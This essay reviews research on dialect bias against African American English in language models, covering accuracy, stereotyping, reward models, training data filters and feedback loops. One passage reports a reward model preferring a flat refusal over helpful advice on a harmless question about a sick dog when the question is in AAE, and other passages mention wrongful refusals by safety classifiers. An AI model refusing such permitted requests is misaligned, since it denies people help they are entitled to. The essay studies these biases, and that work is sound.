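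The less consistent answers in AAE are harder to defend. The researchers asked each model 100 questions, ten times each, and measured how much the answers varied, with zero meaning that all ten agreed. GPT-4 scored 0.54 in Standard English and 0.90 in AAE. An AAE speaker who repeats a question is more likely to get a different answer, and may find it harder to know which one to trust.

### What a switch can lose

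An AAE speaker whose manager changes their shifts every week could write "My manager be changing my shifts". If they standardize it word for word as "My manager is changing my shifts", a chatbot may give advice about a single change instead of a repeated one. Most people who use both varieties would manage the more accurate "keeps changing", but that takes some thought, on top of the effort that AAE speakers describe when they adapt to voice assistants.

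Software translates less reliably. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Nicholas Deas and coauthors in which models routinely lost meaning and tone when converting text between AAE and Standard English. If a company translated users' messages before passing them to its chatbot, the chatbot might answer math questions more accurately but handle other requests less well.

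The accuracy tests can't detect this kind of loss. The people who rewrote the questions had to keep every detail that affects the answer, and a programming exercise has little tone to lose. A better test would compare advice on personal problems, where the wording may be the only sign of whether somebody is joking, annoyed or desperate.

### When the model does the standardizing

Software sometimes shifts text written in African American English (AAE) toward Standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested how strong this tendency is in six open models. The researchers had Gemini translate 17,479 AAE tweets into Standard English, then split each version into a beginning and a continuation. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two continuations, and also asked it to choose between them. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models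 preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

Across the whole test, all six models favored the standard continuation even when the beginning was in AAE. The preference was strongest for negative concord, the use of several negatives to express one negation, as in "ain't nobody". But people wrote the AAE continuations and a language model wrote the standard ones. Models tend to find machine-written text easier to predict, so some of the preference may be for machine-written text over tweets. "Correct" is also a strong word for this experiment, since no model edited anybody's message. The result matters most for autocomplete and other writing tools that suggest what comes next.

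De Timmerman and colleagues took 100 excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers and had models write the next turn, which required no translation. The instructions didn't mention dialect. Between 5.0% and 7.5% of the models' turns contained at least one of five AAE features, compared with 14% of the turns people spoke. The human figure comes from only 100 turns, so it could easily be a few points off.

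Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on was the best of the models at spotting the five features but used them least, so failure to recognize AAE doesn't explain the difference.

### Stereotypes

A model can also answer a question correctly and still treat the person who asked with less respect. The best-known early evidence is a 2024 study by Eve Fleisig and coauthors, in which native speakers of ten varieties of English wrote informal messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Replies to the less prestigious varieties showed poorer comprehension and more stereotyping and condescension. Telling the models to answer in the user's own variety made the stereotyping worse.

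Those models are now old, but newer ones have related problems. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 AAE tweets and versions of them that crowdworkers had written in Standard English. They asked three models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, to rate each tweet for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the AAE versions as less intelligent, less polite and less articulate, and as more aggressive. The differences grew when a model saw both versions together, and naming the dialects made them larger still. (Other versions of Llama didn't consistently show the side-by-side effect.)

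The side-by-side result applies more to software that ranks job applicants or essays than to an ordinary chat, which involves only one person. People being ranked have a strong reason to write in Standard English, even if the software interprets every word of their AAE correctly. It also isn't clear how far a low rating for a tweet predicts worse advice, since a chatbot might rate a message "unsophisticated" when asked and still answer it well.

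### How reward models score AAE

To make a chatbot, developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate sample answers. Next, they use preference data, pairs of replies with one marked as better, to teach it which kind of reply people like. Some developers use those pairs to train a reward model, which then scores the chatbot's replies during training. Any bias the reward model has against a dialect can pass to the chatbot through those scores.

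In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They used programs to convert the prompts and replies into AAE, then checked how often each reward model gave the better reply the higher score. Accuracy was about 4 points lower in AAE on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

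Some of the errors concern the kind of help that a safety system can block. For the prompt "Where can I euthanize my sick dog?", a reward model scored a reply that offered sympathy and suggested a vet above a flat refusal when the replies were in Standard English. When the replies were in AAE, it scored the refusal higher.

The evidence that reward models penalize AAE itself is weaker. All 17 scored the converted replies lower than the originals. But when Mire and colleagues used pairs written by people, six models scored Standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no clear difference. The converted replies may have scored lower because of bad conversions, one of which spells "upload" as "uploat". The human-written pairs have a weakness too, because most are tweets with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score.

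All 17 also preferred a Standard English reply when the prompt was in AAE, again in tests with converted text. For 13 of them, this preference was slightly weaker than when the prompt was in Standard English, so matching the user's dialect helped an AAE reply a little, but not nearly enough to make it the preferred one.

Yang tested whether the dialect of a question changes how reward models score the answer, and the results were more mixed. Ten models scored the same answer to an AAE question and to its Standard English version. On average, the answer scored higher with the Standard English question for programming and with the AAE question for logic and planning, but all the differences were small. The models also scored words found only in the dialect texts higher than words found only in the standard ones, as answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This is weak evidence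 about dialect, because it compared words like "lil" with words like "Calculate". Overall, these models don't seem to penalize people consistently for asking in AAE. The bias is clearer in how they score the dialect of the chatbot's reply.

### Following ten models through training

Kou and colleagues tested ten open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training, because comparing only the original model with the finished chatbot can't show which stage made the chatbot's replies standard. They sent each copy 287 requests, in Standard English and in several other varieties, and measured how far its replies moved toward the user's variety.

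They first ignored anything the model had copied from the request. In what remained, they counted how often the reply used a dialect feature, as a share of the places where it could have used one. Call that share *D*. The convergence ratio is then

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{D(\text{replies to dialect}) - D(\text{replies to standard})}{D(\text{dialect requests}) - D(\text{standard requests})}$$

Suppose users' AAE requests use a feature at 40% of the opportunities and their standard requests never do. If the chatbot uses it at 3% of the opportunities when answering AAE and 1% when answering Standard English, the ratio is .02/.40, or .05. A ratio of 1 would mean that the replies differ as much as the requests do. (For spelling and Singlish, the researchers used the number of features per 100 words instead.)

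The table shows the ratios for one of the ten, OLMo-2-7B.

| Stage of training | British spelling | Informal English | AAE | Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | .171 | .023 | .001 | .004 |
| Imitating sample answers | .120 | .039 | .001 | .004 |
| Learning from preference data | .058 | .009 | .001 | .002 |
| Practicing tasks with checkable answers | .060 | .007 | .000 | .002 |

Preference training lowered the ratio for informal English in all ten models and for British spelling in nine. In that sense, it makes replies more standard for everyone. But there was almost no AAE for it to remove. OLMo-2-7B barely matched AAE even before it was trained to chat, although its ratio was .022 when it continued an AAE user's text.

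Five commercial chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also answered AAE in Standard English, with ratios of .009 or less. They did adapt to British spelling, with ratios of .089 to .207, and to Nigerian Pidgin, with ratios of .116 to .502, so training doesn't make standard replies unavoidable. When asked to write in AAE, OLMo-2-7B used the dialect's features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% by default, so a lack of ability doesn't always explain standard replies either.

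### What the training update favors

Two chatbots can give everyone standard replies and still have learned different things about whom to match. To look for this, Kou and colleagues wrote two versions of each reply, identical except for dialect features, and measured how much a stage of training changed the probability of each. Let *r* be the average change in log-probability per token, so that a positive value means training made the reply more likely. The "matching bonus" for AAE is

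$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{MB} = {} & [r(\text{AAE reply}) - r(\text{standard reply})]_{\text{AAE user}} \\ & - [r(\text{AAE reply}) - r(\text{standard reply})]_{\text{standard user}}\end{aligned}$$

Suppose training lowers the AAE reply relative to the standard one by .06 when the user writes AAE, and by .04 when the user writes Standard English. The bonus is -.06 - (-.04), or -.02. Subtracting the second difference removes any general push against AAE replies, so the bonus measures whether training encourages the model to save them for AAE speakers. Here the bonus is negative because training pushes against AAE replies more when the user writes AAE.

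Preference training gave AAE a negative bonus in nine of the ten models, while the bonus for British spelling was mostly close to zero. After adjustment for the length of the replies and how likely they already were, all ten updates favored matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish, by an average of .020 per token. That is about 2% for a single token, but it compounds to roughly a factor of seven over a 100-token reply.

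The "all ten" result needs some caution. Kou and colleagues added that analysis after registering their plans. Their registered analysis points the same way in nine models but is statistically clear in only two. They also compared spelling with grammar and vocabulary, and a model may find it easier to learn to write *colour* for British users than to learn where AAE allows a missing *is*. Prestige is a plausible explanation for the difference, but this experiment can't establish it.

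### Teaching a chatbot to match without overdoing it

The obvious remedy is to add preference pairs that favor the dialect reply over the standard one. In a small model, OLMo-2-1B, this had no detectable effect until such pairs made up a third of the preference data. The model then overused dialect features, adding them to replies to Standard English users and using Singlish features at up to nine times the user's own rate.

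Kou and colleagues' solution, calibrated accommodation pairs, starts with a standard reply and makes two dialect versions of it. One uses dialect features about as often as the user does, and the other has them in every sentence. Training then rewards three choices:

- For a dialect user, the matched reply beats the standard one.
- For a dialect user, the matched reply also beats the exaggerated one.
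- For a Standard English user, the standard reply beats the exaggerated one.

This partly worked. For features that the pairs hadn't included, the convergence ratio rose from .002 to .176, and Standard English users got almost no unwanted dialect. The model also followed instructions as well as before. But it met only two of the five goals the researchers had set in advance. Its AAE replies used the trained features at just 17% of the user's rate and didn't follow changes in that rate closely enough, and it sometimes used dialect after a user had asked for Standard English. In a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the ratio rose by .017, just short of the target of .02.

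*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tried a method that needs no retraining. The researchers averaged the difference between a model's internal activity on AAE text and on the same text in Standard English, then added some of that difference while the model was running. This moved the models' choices toward the user's dialect about twice as much as the best of the alternatives they tested, which included rewording the prompt.

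### Whether AAE speakers want replies in AAE

Both remedies depend on the assumption that matching the user's language is an improvement, but many AAE speakers seem to disagree. In a 2025 study by Sarah Finch and coauthors, which De Timmerman and colleagues cite, AAE speakers rated text chatbots less favorably as the chatbots used more AAE features. According to Mire and colleagues, the lower ratings covered trustworthiness and whether the language suited the chatbot's role. A user who writes in AAE may therefore want a reply in standard English.

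Bad imitation may be part of the reason. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' writing with AAE tweets and found that GPT-4o used habitual *be* about twice as often as people did, while Llama used it about a tenth as often. GPT-4o's overuse of the dialect's best-known feature is close to caricature. But even perfect AAE could be unwelcome from a company's software, much as people might dislike a bank writing to them in their own slang.

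Understanding AAE and writing it are separate skills, and people can want one without the other. Jeffrey Basoah and coauthors found in 2025 that African American users of AI writing tools felt alienated both when the tools failed to recognize AAE and when they tried to imitate it. A chatbot that understood AAE as accurately as Standard English and replied in plain Standard English would resolve both complaints.

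It wouldn't suit everyone. The Black Americans whom Sandoval and colleagues surveyed were more open to AAE in informal settings, and they wanted a say in when a model uses it. The simplest way to give them that is to let users ask for AAE. De Timmerman and colleagues object that this leaves the people whom these systems already serve worst to secure equal treatment for themselves. They would rather have models pick up the right style from context, but a model that guesses will sometimes use AAE with people who don't want it. With a saved setting, users would at least have to ask only once.

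## How much dialect reaches the training data

The text that developers train chatbots on contains very little AAE. There is good evidence that some AAE was never collected, that filters removed some, and that the tools used to count it fail to recognize some. AAE speakers may also avoid the dialect online, partly because of safety classifiers, but there is hardly any evidence for this.

Developers train on web text, on preference data and, in some cases, on logs of people's chats.

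### Web text

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections of mostly English text for AAE. They counted a document as AAE if that was its most likely variety according to the detector Blodgett and coauthors built from tweets. The table shows some of the results.

| Collection | Documents | Share labeled AAE |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |
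| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 0.08% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 48.6 billion | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |

In the datasets other than FineWeb-Edu, between about one document in 14,000 and one in 560 is in African American English (AAE). FineWeb-Edu's share is tiny, as expected, because it keeps only pages that look educational. The RedPajama-v2 and FineWeb figures come from samples, and the RedPajama-v2 figure has a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points.

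This is far below what US demographics would suggest, as Deas and colleagues point out, but the population isn't a good baseline for measuring avoidance. Many African Americans don't speak AAE, and those who do often write to strangers in Standard English. Patents, news sites and Wikipedia are among the biggest sources of text in C4, and their writers generally use Standard English.

The counts are also unreliable. Three native AAE speakers with training in linguistics or language technology read 1,054 of the C4 documents that the detector had flagged. The detector was least accurate when it was most confident. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the documents it gave a 50–60% probability of AAE, but in only 23.0% of those it gave 90% or more. Many of its mistakes were lists of search terms or the names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

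Weighting those results by the number of documents at each level of confidence suggests that about 42% really contain AAE. If that held for everything the detector flagged in C4, the true share would be nearer 0.03% than 0.07%. But the detector can also miss a few lines of AAE in a document that is otherwise in Standard English, so the 0.07% estimate could be too high or too low.

This weakness also matters for the earlier studies of classifier bias. The detector should work better on tweets than on web pages, since its makers built it from tweets. But if it labels a tweet AAE partly because of slang or profanity, and a toxicity classifier flags the same words, some of the link between AAE and flags comes from how the researchers chose the tweets. Kim and colleagues' paired image prompts avoid this problem.

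### Imitations and song lyrics

Much of the AAE in C4 may not come from AAE speakers. The annotators judged that 51% of the documents containing features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those (70%) looked machine-written. Others were social media posts by companies, such as "Ball out by clicking the link below", or posts by forum users exaggerating the dialect. Some documents were in other varieties that share features with AAE, such as Hawaiian Creole.

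About 12% of the documents labeled AAE in C4 share a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues consider this an underimate because their method misses lyrics with altered spelling. But eight tokens is only about six words, so some matches could be everyday phrases. Lyrics can be valid examples of AAE, but they're a poor guide to how someone would ask a chatbot for help with a landlord.

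The annotators also thought that 24.5% of the C4 texts they rated reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% would be inappropriate for a chatbot to write. They agreed about stereotypes no more often than by chance, so the first figure mostly reflects three people's separate opinions. Still, a model that learns AAE from advertisements, parodies and lyrics might well exaggerate it. That could help explain GPT-4o's overuse of habitual *be*, although Deas and colleagues didn't test this.

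More AAE in the training data would therefore not always be better. Collecting it without speakers' consent could also expose private conversations, a risk that Deas and colleagues raise.

### What filters remove

The clearest case of a filter removing AAE is the word list that Google's researchers used to clean C4. They dropped every document containing any word on the list, which includes "sex", "porn" and the *-a* form of the n-word. The list was originally compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting rude searches.

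Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English, 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Much of what it removed was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% were in largely sexual groups, while other groups were about science, medicine or law.

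The counts in *Data Caricatures* agree fairly well. The list cut the number of AAE documents from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, while the whole collection shrank by about 8%. Both studies used Blodgett's detector, though, which relies on vocabulary. The detector is more likely to miss AAE without slang, which is also less likely to contain a listed word, so the true loss may be smaller.

Even a loss of 42% doesn't explain why AAE is so rare. Without the list, its share of C4 would be 0.11% instead of 0.07%. Most of the dialect was never on the pages that Google's researchers collected, or else it disappeared in an earlier step of the cleaning. Nor can fear of a chatbot's filter have kept it off those pages, because C4 is older than ChatGPT. (Fear of social media moderation could have played some part.)

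Developers now also filter with trained classifiers. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity or quality on equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave the AAE documents lower average scores, which makes those documents more likely to be removed.

I would not put much weight on the 13. The researchers selected documents that the detector rated at least 80% likely to be AAE, but in C4 fewer than a third of such documents contained any AAE. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the low scores were for keyword lists, which a quality filter *should* remove.

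Their other test used text that is much more likely to be AAE: interview transcripts, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. This fits Harris and colleagues' finding that vocabulary affects toxicity classifiers' scores much more than grammar does, although the test had no Standard English transcripts for comparison. Very few transcripts of everyday AAE are online, so the choice of sources may affect the amount of AAE in the training data more than the choice of filter does.

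Quality filters can also favor some groups of writers without referring to dialect. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-3 filter, a classifier trained to tell Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from random web pages. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools.

Articles from bigger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. The average score was one percentage point higher where local house prices were double, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. All the school and area characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

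Style and subject affected the scores more. Among opinion pieces, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and writing about Donald Trump and the election instead of food raised it by 35. Yet unreliable news sites scored as well as reliable ones. The researchers didn't measure dialect, and school newspapers probably contain little of it. But a filter that gives conversational writing lower scores could remove a lot of African American English, even if the dialect itself had no effect on the score.

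### Unlearning the dialect

A model that has learned some AAE can also get worse at it later. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four methods for reducing toxic output on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One method was to train it further on comments that annotators had considered nontoxic. The others used a classifier or a second model to steer or select what GPT-2 wrote.

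They measured the damage with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

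The test texts were nontoxic AAE tweets and Standard English versions of them. Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE tweets. Under the strongest setting of one method, it was almost 400 times as high. Nobody would release a model in that state, but the gap also widened as the researchers strengthened the other methods that change the model's predictions.

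Crowdworkers found that detoxified models, given the first half of a tweet, were more likely to go off topic when the tweet was in African American English (AAE).

Xu and colleagues argue that when annotators label AAE as toxic, a model trained to avoid toxicity learns to avoid the dialect too. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by repeating the experiment with corrected labels. Another possible explanation is that the training examples were comments from news sites, which AAE tweets may resemble less than Standard English tweets do. Developers now rely more on preference training, so the size of the effect in GPT-2 is weak evidence about current chatbots.

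The paper warns that AAE speakers may have to switch to Standard English for such systems to work. If they did, a safety measure would have pushed them toward standardized language because they needed to be understood, even though none of them feared being flagged.

### Preference data and chat logs

Kou and colleagues searched for AAE and Singlish in the prompts of two preference datasets and in 162,842 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. For comparison, they ran the same detectors on Dolly-15k, a set of plain instructions written by people.

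| Text | Detectors for | Share flagged | Flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B preference prompts | AAE or Singlish | 0.81% | At most 2 of 8, both sets together |
| Tülu-3 preference prompts | AAE or Singlish | 0.64% | (as above) |
| WildChat messages | AAE | 0.50% | 3 of 13 |
| WildChat messages | Singlish | 0.04% | 0 of 5 |
| Dolly-15k instructions | AAE or Singlish | 0.03% | Not checked |

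Most flags in the samples were wrong. For WildChat, a panel with PhD-level training confirmed both flags for *ain't* but only one of 11 for multiple negation. The false flags were mostly templates for creative writing, computer code and names. Correcting for these errors gives an African American English share of about 0.12%, or roughly 200 messages, with a plausible range of 0.04% to 0.25%.

The check on the preference data is even weaker, because an AI agent did it and looked at only eight flags. If a quarter of the flags are correct, about 0.2% of the OLMo prompts contain dialect.

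The detectors also miss a lot of dialect. For AAE, they look for *ain't*, *y'all*, *finna* or *gon*, multiple negation, and *done* for a completed action ("he done left"). Kou and colleagues left out the missing *is* and the bare verb in "she walk", two of the most common features of AAE, because their detectors for those kept flagging Standard English. In the request about theater tickets, only "y'all" would count. If it were replaced with "you", the message would be classed as Standard English, despite "who keep dragging me" and "the budget been canceled".

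A confirmed AAE feature doesn't prove that an AAE speaker wrote the message, because white Southerners also say *y'all*, and many varieties of English have *ain't* and multiple negation.

The WildChat search also didn't cover everything people typed. Kou and colleagues left out messages marked as toxic, and if AAE is more likely to be marked that way than standardized English, this removed AAE before anyone counted it. They also left out messages of fewer than 20 words, which may well be the ones people write most casually.

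The preference data showed no sign that raters penalized AAE, but the replies they compared contained almost none. Where a prompt in the OLMo-2-7B set contained a flagged AAE feature, the preferred and rejected replies had the same density of AAE features in 87% of pairs, and the average difference was close to zero.

Detectors flagged 0.12% of WildChat messages and 0.07% of C4 documents as AAE, but these figures don't show that people use more AAE with chatbots than on the web. The WildChat detector checks a short message for a handful of grammatical features and words, while the C4 detector classifies a whole page by its vocabulary.

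### Why scarcity isn't evidence of a shift

The share of AAE in a chat log depends on at least four things besides detector errors:

$$\text{share} = S \times W \times (1 - A) \times K$$

Here *S* is the share of messages from AAE speakers. *W* is the share of those messages that would contain a detectable feature if the speakers weren't worried about a filter. *A* is the fraction of such messages that they standardize because of that worry, and *K* is the fraction of AAE messages that survive later filtering.

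Suppose AAE speakers send 4% of the messages, 5% of those would contain a detectable feature, and 60% of the AAE messages survive. The share is then 0.12% even if nobody standardizes anything out of worry. If they instead send 8% of the messages, 10% of those would contain a feature, and 90% survive, worried speakers would have to standardize five out of every six AAE messages to produce the same share. We can't tell from WildChat which of these invented sets of numbers is closer to the truth.

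A small share of dialect in the training data is consistent with either a very large shift by users toward standardized language or no shift at all. The table lists the other explanations for a small share and the data that would test them.

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| People write more formally than they speak | The same person's texts to friends, emails to strangers and messages to a chatbot |
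| People use chatbots for work and school | The same person's messages sorted by task |
| Public logs include few AAE speakers | Logs donated by people whose dialect is known |
| Detectors miss features | A random sample of unflagged messages, read by linguists who speak AAE |
| Filters remove text after people write it | Counts of AAE before and after each filter |

Formality is probably part of the answer, since AAE features are rarer in writing than in speech even when people write to each other. Counting signs of casual writing unrelated to dialect, such as "lol" and missing capitals, would help test this. If AAE speakers also drop those when writing to a chatbot, they are being more formal in general, but if they keep them and drop only the AAE features, formality can't be the whole explanation.

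The task should also affect how people write, as the topic did for the students in Curaçao and Aruba who chatted with GPT-5.5. Someone who pastes in a cover letter for correction is likely to use Standard English whatever they think of filters.

WildChat may not represent AAE speakers well because, as Blevins notes, it comes from people who opted in. People who distrust AI companies have more reason to refuse, and they may also be the most likely to suspect a filter and change how they write. If so, the log leaves out the people who would show that change.

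To find out how much dialect the detectors miss, someone has to read unflagged messages. Kou and colleagues' panel read only two, which is far too few, and found no dialect in either. If only 0.12% of messages contain AAE, 5,000 random messages would include about six. It would take less work to start with people known to write AAE and check what the detectors find in their texts.

The most useful data would be messages that the same people sent to friends and to a chatbot, collected before any filtering. Differences between the two sets couldn't then be explained by who uses the chatbot. Dialect features that the detector misses would also matter less, because the same detector would be used on both sets. The comparison would show whether people use less dialect with a chatbot, but not why, because a chatbot differs from a friend in many ways.

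Adding the person's emails to strangers would help. If they write to the chatbot much as they write to strangers, habit is enough to explain the shift. If they use even more standard English with the chatbot, something about the chatbot is responsible. That could be the wish to be understood or fear of a filter, and separating the two would take an experiment like the one proposed earlier.

### Losses from filters and losses from users

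Filters can only remove text that people have already written. The word list used to filter C4 removed AAE documents, and any AAE in the WildChat messages marked as toxic was lost in the same way. Detoxification had a similar effect on GPT-2, weakening what the model had already learned. Developers could reverse these losses by changing a filter or a label if they had kept the original text.

If African American English (AAE) is missing from a complete, unfiltered record of what people typed, no data filter removed it. Either the people in the record don't speak AAE or they chose not to write it there, and only some of those who chose not to could be reacting to a safety classifier. A fairer filter couldn't recover AAE messages that were never written. It could at most change what people write later, if they heard about it.

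Some African American English (AAE) is missing from training data for other reasons. When an AAE speaker gives up on a chatbot after a wrongful refusal, the classifier has reduced the amount of AAE without making anyone's language more standard. People also use AAE most with friends and family, and most of those conversations never reach a public web page.

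## Whether the effects reinforce each other

When AAE speakers stop using a chatbot or switch to Standard English, developers who train on its conversations collect less AAE. If the next model then handles AAE worse, more speakers have a reason to switch, leaving even less AAE to train the model after that. Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026), in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, describe a similar self-reinforcing cycle for Sa'idi, a stigmatized dialect of Egyptian Arabic, but they tested models, not speakers. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026) describes a similar cycle for Hakka, a Chinese minority language, and treats its effect on speakers as an open question.

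### When users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out the mathematics for users who quit. A company retrains its model in rounds, each time on data from whoever still uses it. The expected number of users in group *k*, and the group's share of all users, change like this:

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k, \qquad \alpha_k^{(t+1)} = \frac{\lambda_k^{(t+1)}}{\sum_j \lambda_j^{(t+1)}}$$

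Here λ is the number of users, *R* is the average error that the group suffers from the current model θ, and ν is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the error rises. The number of newcomers each round is *b*, and α is the group's share. The company then picks the model with the lowest average error:

$$\theta^{(t)} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_k \alpha_k^{(t)} R_k(\theta)$$

A group with a small share barely affects that average, so the model can serve it badly at little cost to the total.

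Suppose a group has 1,000 users, keeps 70% of them each round and gains 300 newcomers, so it stays at 1,000. If a worse model cuts retention to 60%, the group shrinks to 900, then 840, and eventually settles at 750. But the group's smaller share makes the next model worse for its members, which cuts retention again.

Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly each step affects the next. For *k* groups that start with equal numbers and equal errors, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the balance is unstable if

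$$\rho_{\max}\big(\nabla L\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L^{\top}\big) > \frac{1-\nu(R)}{-\nu'(R)/k}$$

The left side measures how much a small change in the groups' shares can raise one group's error, and it is large when the groups need different things from the model. Here ∇*L* contains the direction in which each group's error rises, *H* is the curvature of the average error, and ρ is the largest eigenvalue. The right side is small when few users leave each round but many more would leave if the error rose. High turnover protects a small group because newcomers keep restoring the balance.

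In their simplest example, a model has to predict a single number, which is -1 for one group and 1 for the other. It starts by predicting 0, which is equally wrong for both. With squared error and retention equal to *e* to the power of minus the error, the left side is 4 and the right side is about 3.4, so the balance is unstable. If one group gains a lead of 10 users by chance, the lead grows to about 11 after the next round. The other group's share eventually falls toward zero, even though new users from that group keep arriving.

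The condition is for groups of equal size. A more general version covers minorities, but applying it to AAE speakers would require knowing how quickly they stop using a chatbot when it gets worse, and nobody has measured that.

### A test with retyped tweets

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the idea on software that suggests the next word. They trained it on 366,361 tweets, varying the share of AAE from 10% to 90%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then retyped ten tweets, all in AAE or all in Standard English, by clicking on an on-screen keyboard with suggestions. Afterwards they said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The researchers used the 1,000 responses they collected to simulate what would happen over many rounds.

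The workers stood in for AAE users by copying AAE tweets, and nobody checked whether they spoke the dialect. The question about their "own writing task" makes this worse, because a worker who never writes AAE would be judging the suggestions for a different purpose. Nobody actually quit, either. The researchers also filled in the values between the shares they had tested with a curve that could only rise or only fall, so the simulation assumed that retention never changes direction as the share increases.

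The test does show how a modest difference in retention could add up. Their remedy raised retention in the AAE condition from 70% to 85%. With a steady flow of *b* newcomers per period and a retention rate of ν, a group settles at *b*/(1 - ν) users, so the increase would double the group's long-run size.

The remedy is distributionally robust optimization, which trains the model for the worst mixture of users within some distance of the observed one. In practice, it minimizes

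$$C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(\theta;Z)-\eta)_+^2\big]\Big)^{1/2} + \eta$$

where ℓ is the error on one example and η is a cutoff. Examples with errors below the cutoff count for nothing, and the rest count by the square of the excess. With a cutoff of 2, errors of 1, 3 and 5 would count as 0, 1 and 9. The constant *C* grows as the smallest group that the developer wants to protect gets smaller.

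This method doesn't require the company to know who speaks AAE, which is a big advantage for a chatbot. But spam and garbled text also have high errors, and Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't easily distinguish them from a minority group's text. Even when the groups are known, the benefit may be small. When Kim and colleagues tried a related method on an image-prompt filter, nearly all the improvement came from showing the model its dialect examples more often.

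### When users stay but write differently

AAE speakers who switch to Standard English don't leave, so λ stays the same and the company sees no drop in users. Its accuracy figures may improve. In Yang's test, GPT-5.5 answered 88.0% of questions correctly in AAE and 91.1% in Standard English. If AAE speakers standardized 30% of such questions, their measured accuracy would rise to 88.9% without any change to the model. Robust optimization wouldn't help, because it can only give extra weight to dialect that somebody has written.

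In an illustrative calculation of how the shift could combine with filtering, 100 of 1,000 harmless messages start in dialect, and the shift turns 30% of those into Standard English. The filter removes 32.37% of dialect messages and 15.58% of standard ones. These are the false positive rates that Kim and colleagues found for AAE and Standard English in the image-prompt filter NSFW-T.

| What happens | Dialect messages left | Standard messages left | Dialect share |
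|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Shift only | 70 | 930 | 7% |
| Filter only | 68 | 760 | 8.2% |
| Both | 47 | 785 | 5.7% |

The filter removes slightly more dialect messages than the shift does, but it lowers the share less because it removes standard messages too. Together they eliminate more than half of the dialect messages. That still isn't reinforcement, since the filter removes the same fraction of dialect messages whether or not anyone has shifted. (The shift also rescues some messages. Of the 100 that started in dialect, 73 get past the filter in some form if speakers standardize 30 of them, compared with 68 if they standardize none. What AAE speakers talk about is then better represented, even though their dialect isn't.)

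These inputs are chosen to make the effect visible. The example assumes that AAE makes up 10% of the text, but its estimated share in WildChat is about 0.12%. There is also no evidence that anyone cleans chat logs with NSFW-T. OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost no harmless prompts in either variety, so filtering with it would leave the share at 10% if nobody shifted.

The effects start to reinforce each other in the next round if the loss of dialect makes the model worse and more people switch as a result. The gain, *g*, is the further loss caused by each point of lost dialect. If the first round removes 30% of the dialect messages and *g* is 0.1, later rounds remove another 3%, then 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 33%. If *g* is 0.5, the total is 60%. If *g* is 0.7, almost nothing is left. If *g* is 1 or more, even a tiny first loss would lead to further losses until the dialect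 was gone. In the example with -1 and 1, the equivalent figure was about 1.1.

Nobody has measured *g* for chatbots. Habit would keep it low, because people who learned at school to write Standard English to strangers will write it to chatbots too, no matter how well the model understands AAE.

### People who find it harder to adapt

The calculation so far treats all dialect speakers alike, but standardizing takes some people more effort than others. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) analyze a classifier with one public threshold and two groups, one of which can adapt to it more easily. They prove that any threshold worth choosing can err only by wrongly accepting members of the group that adapts more easily or wrongly rejecting members of the other group.

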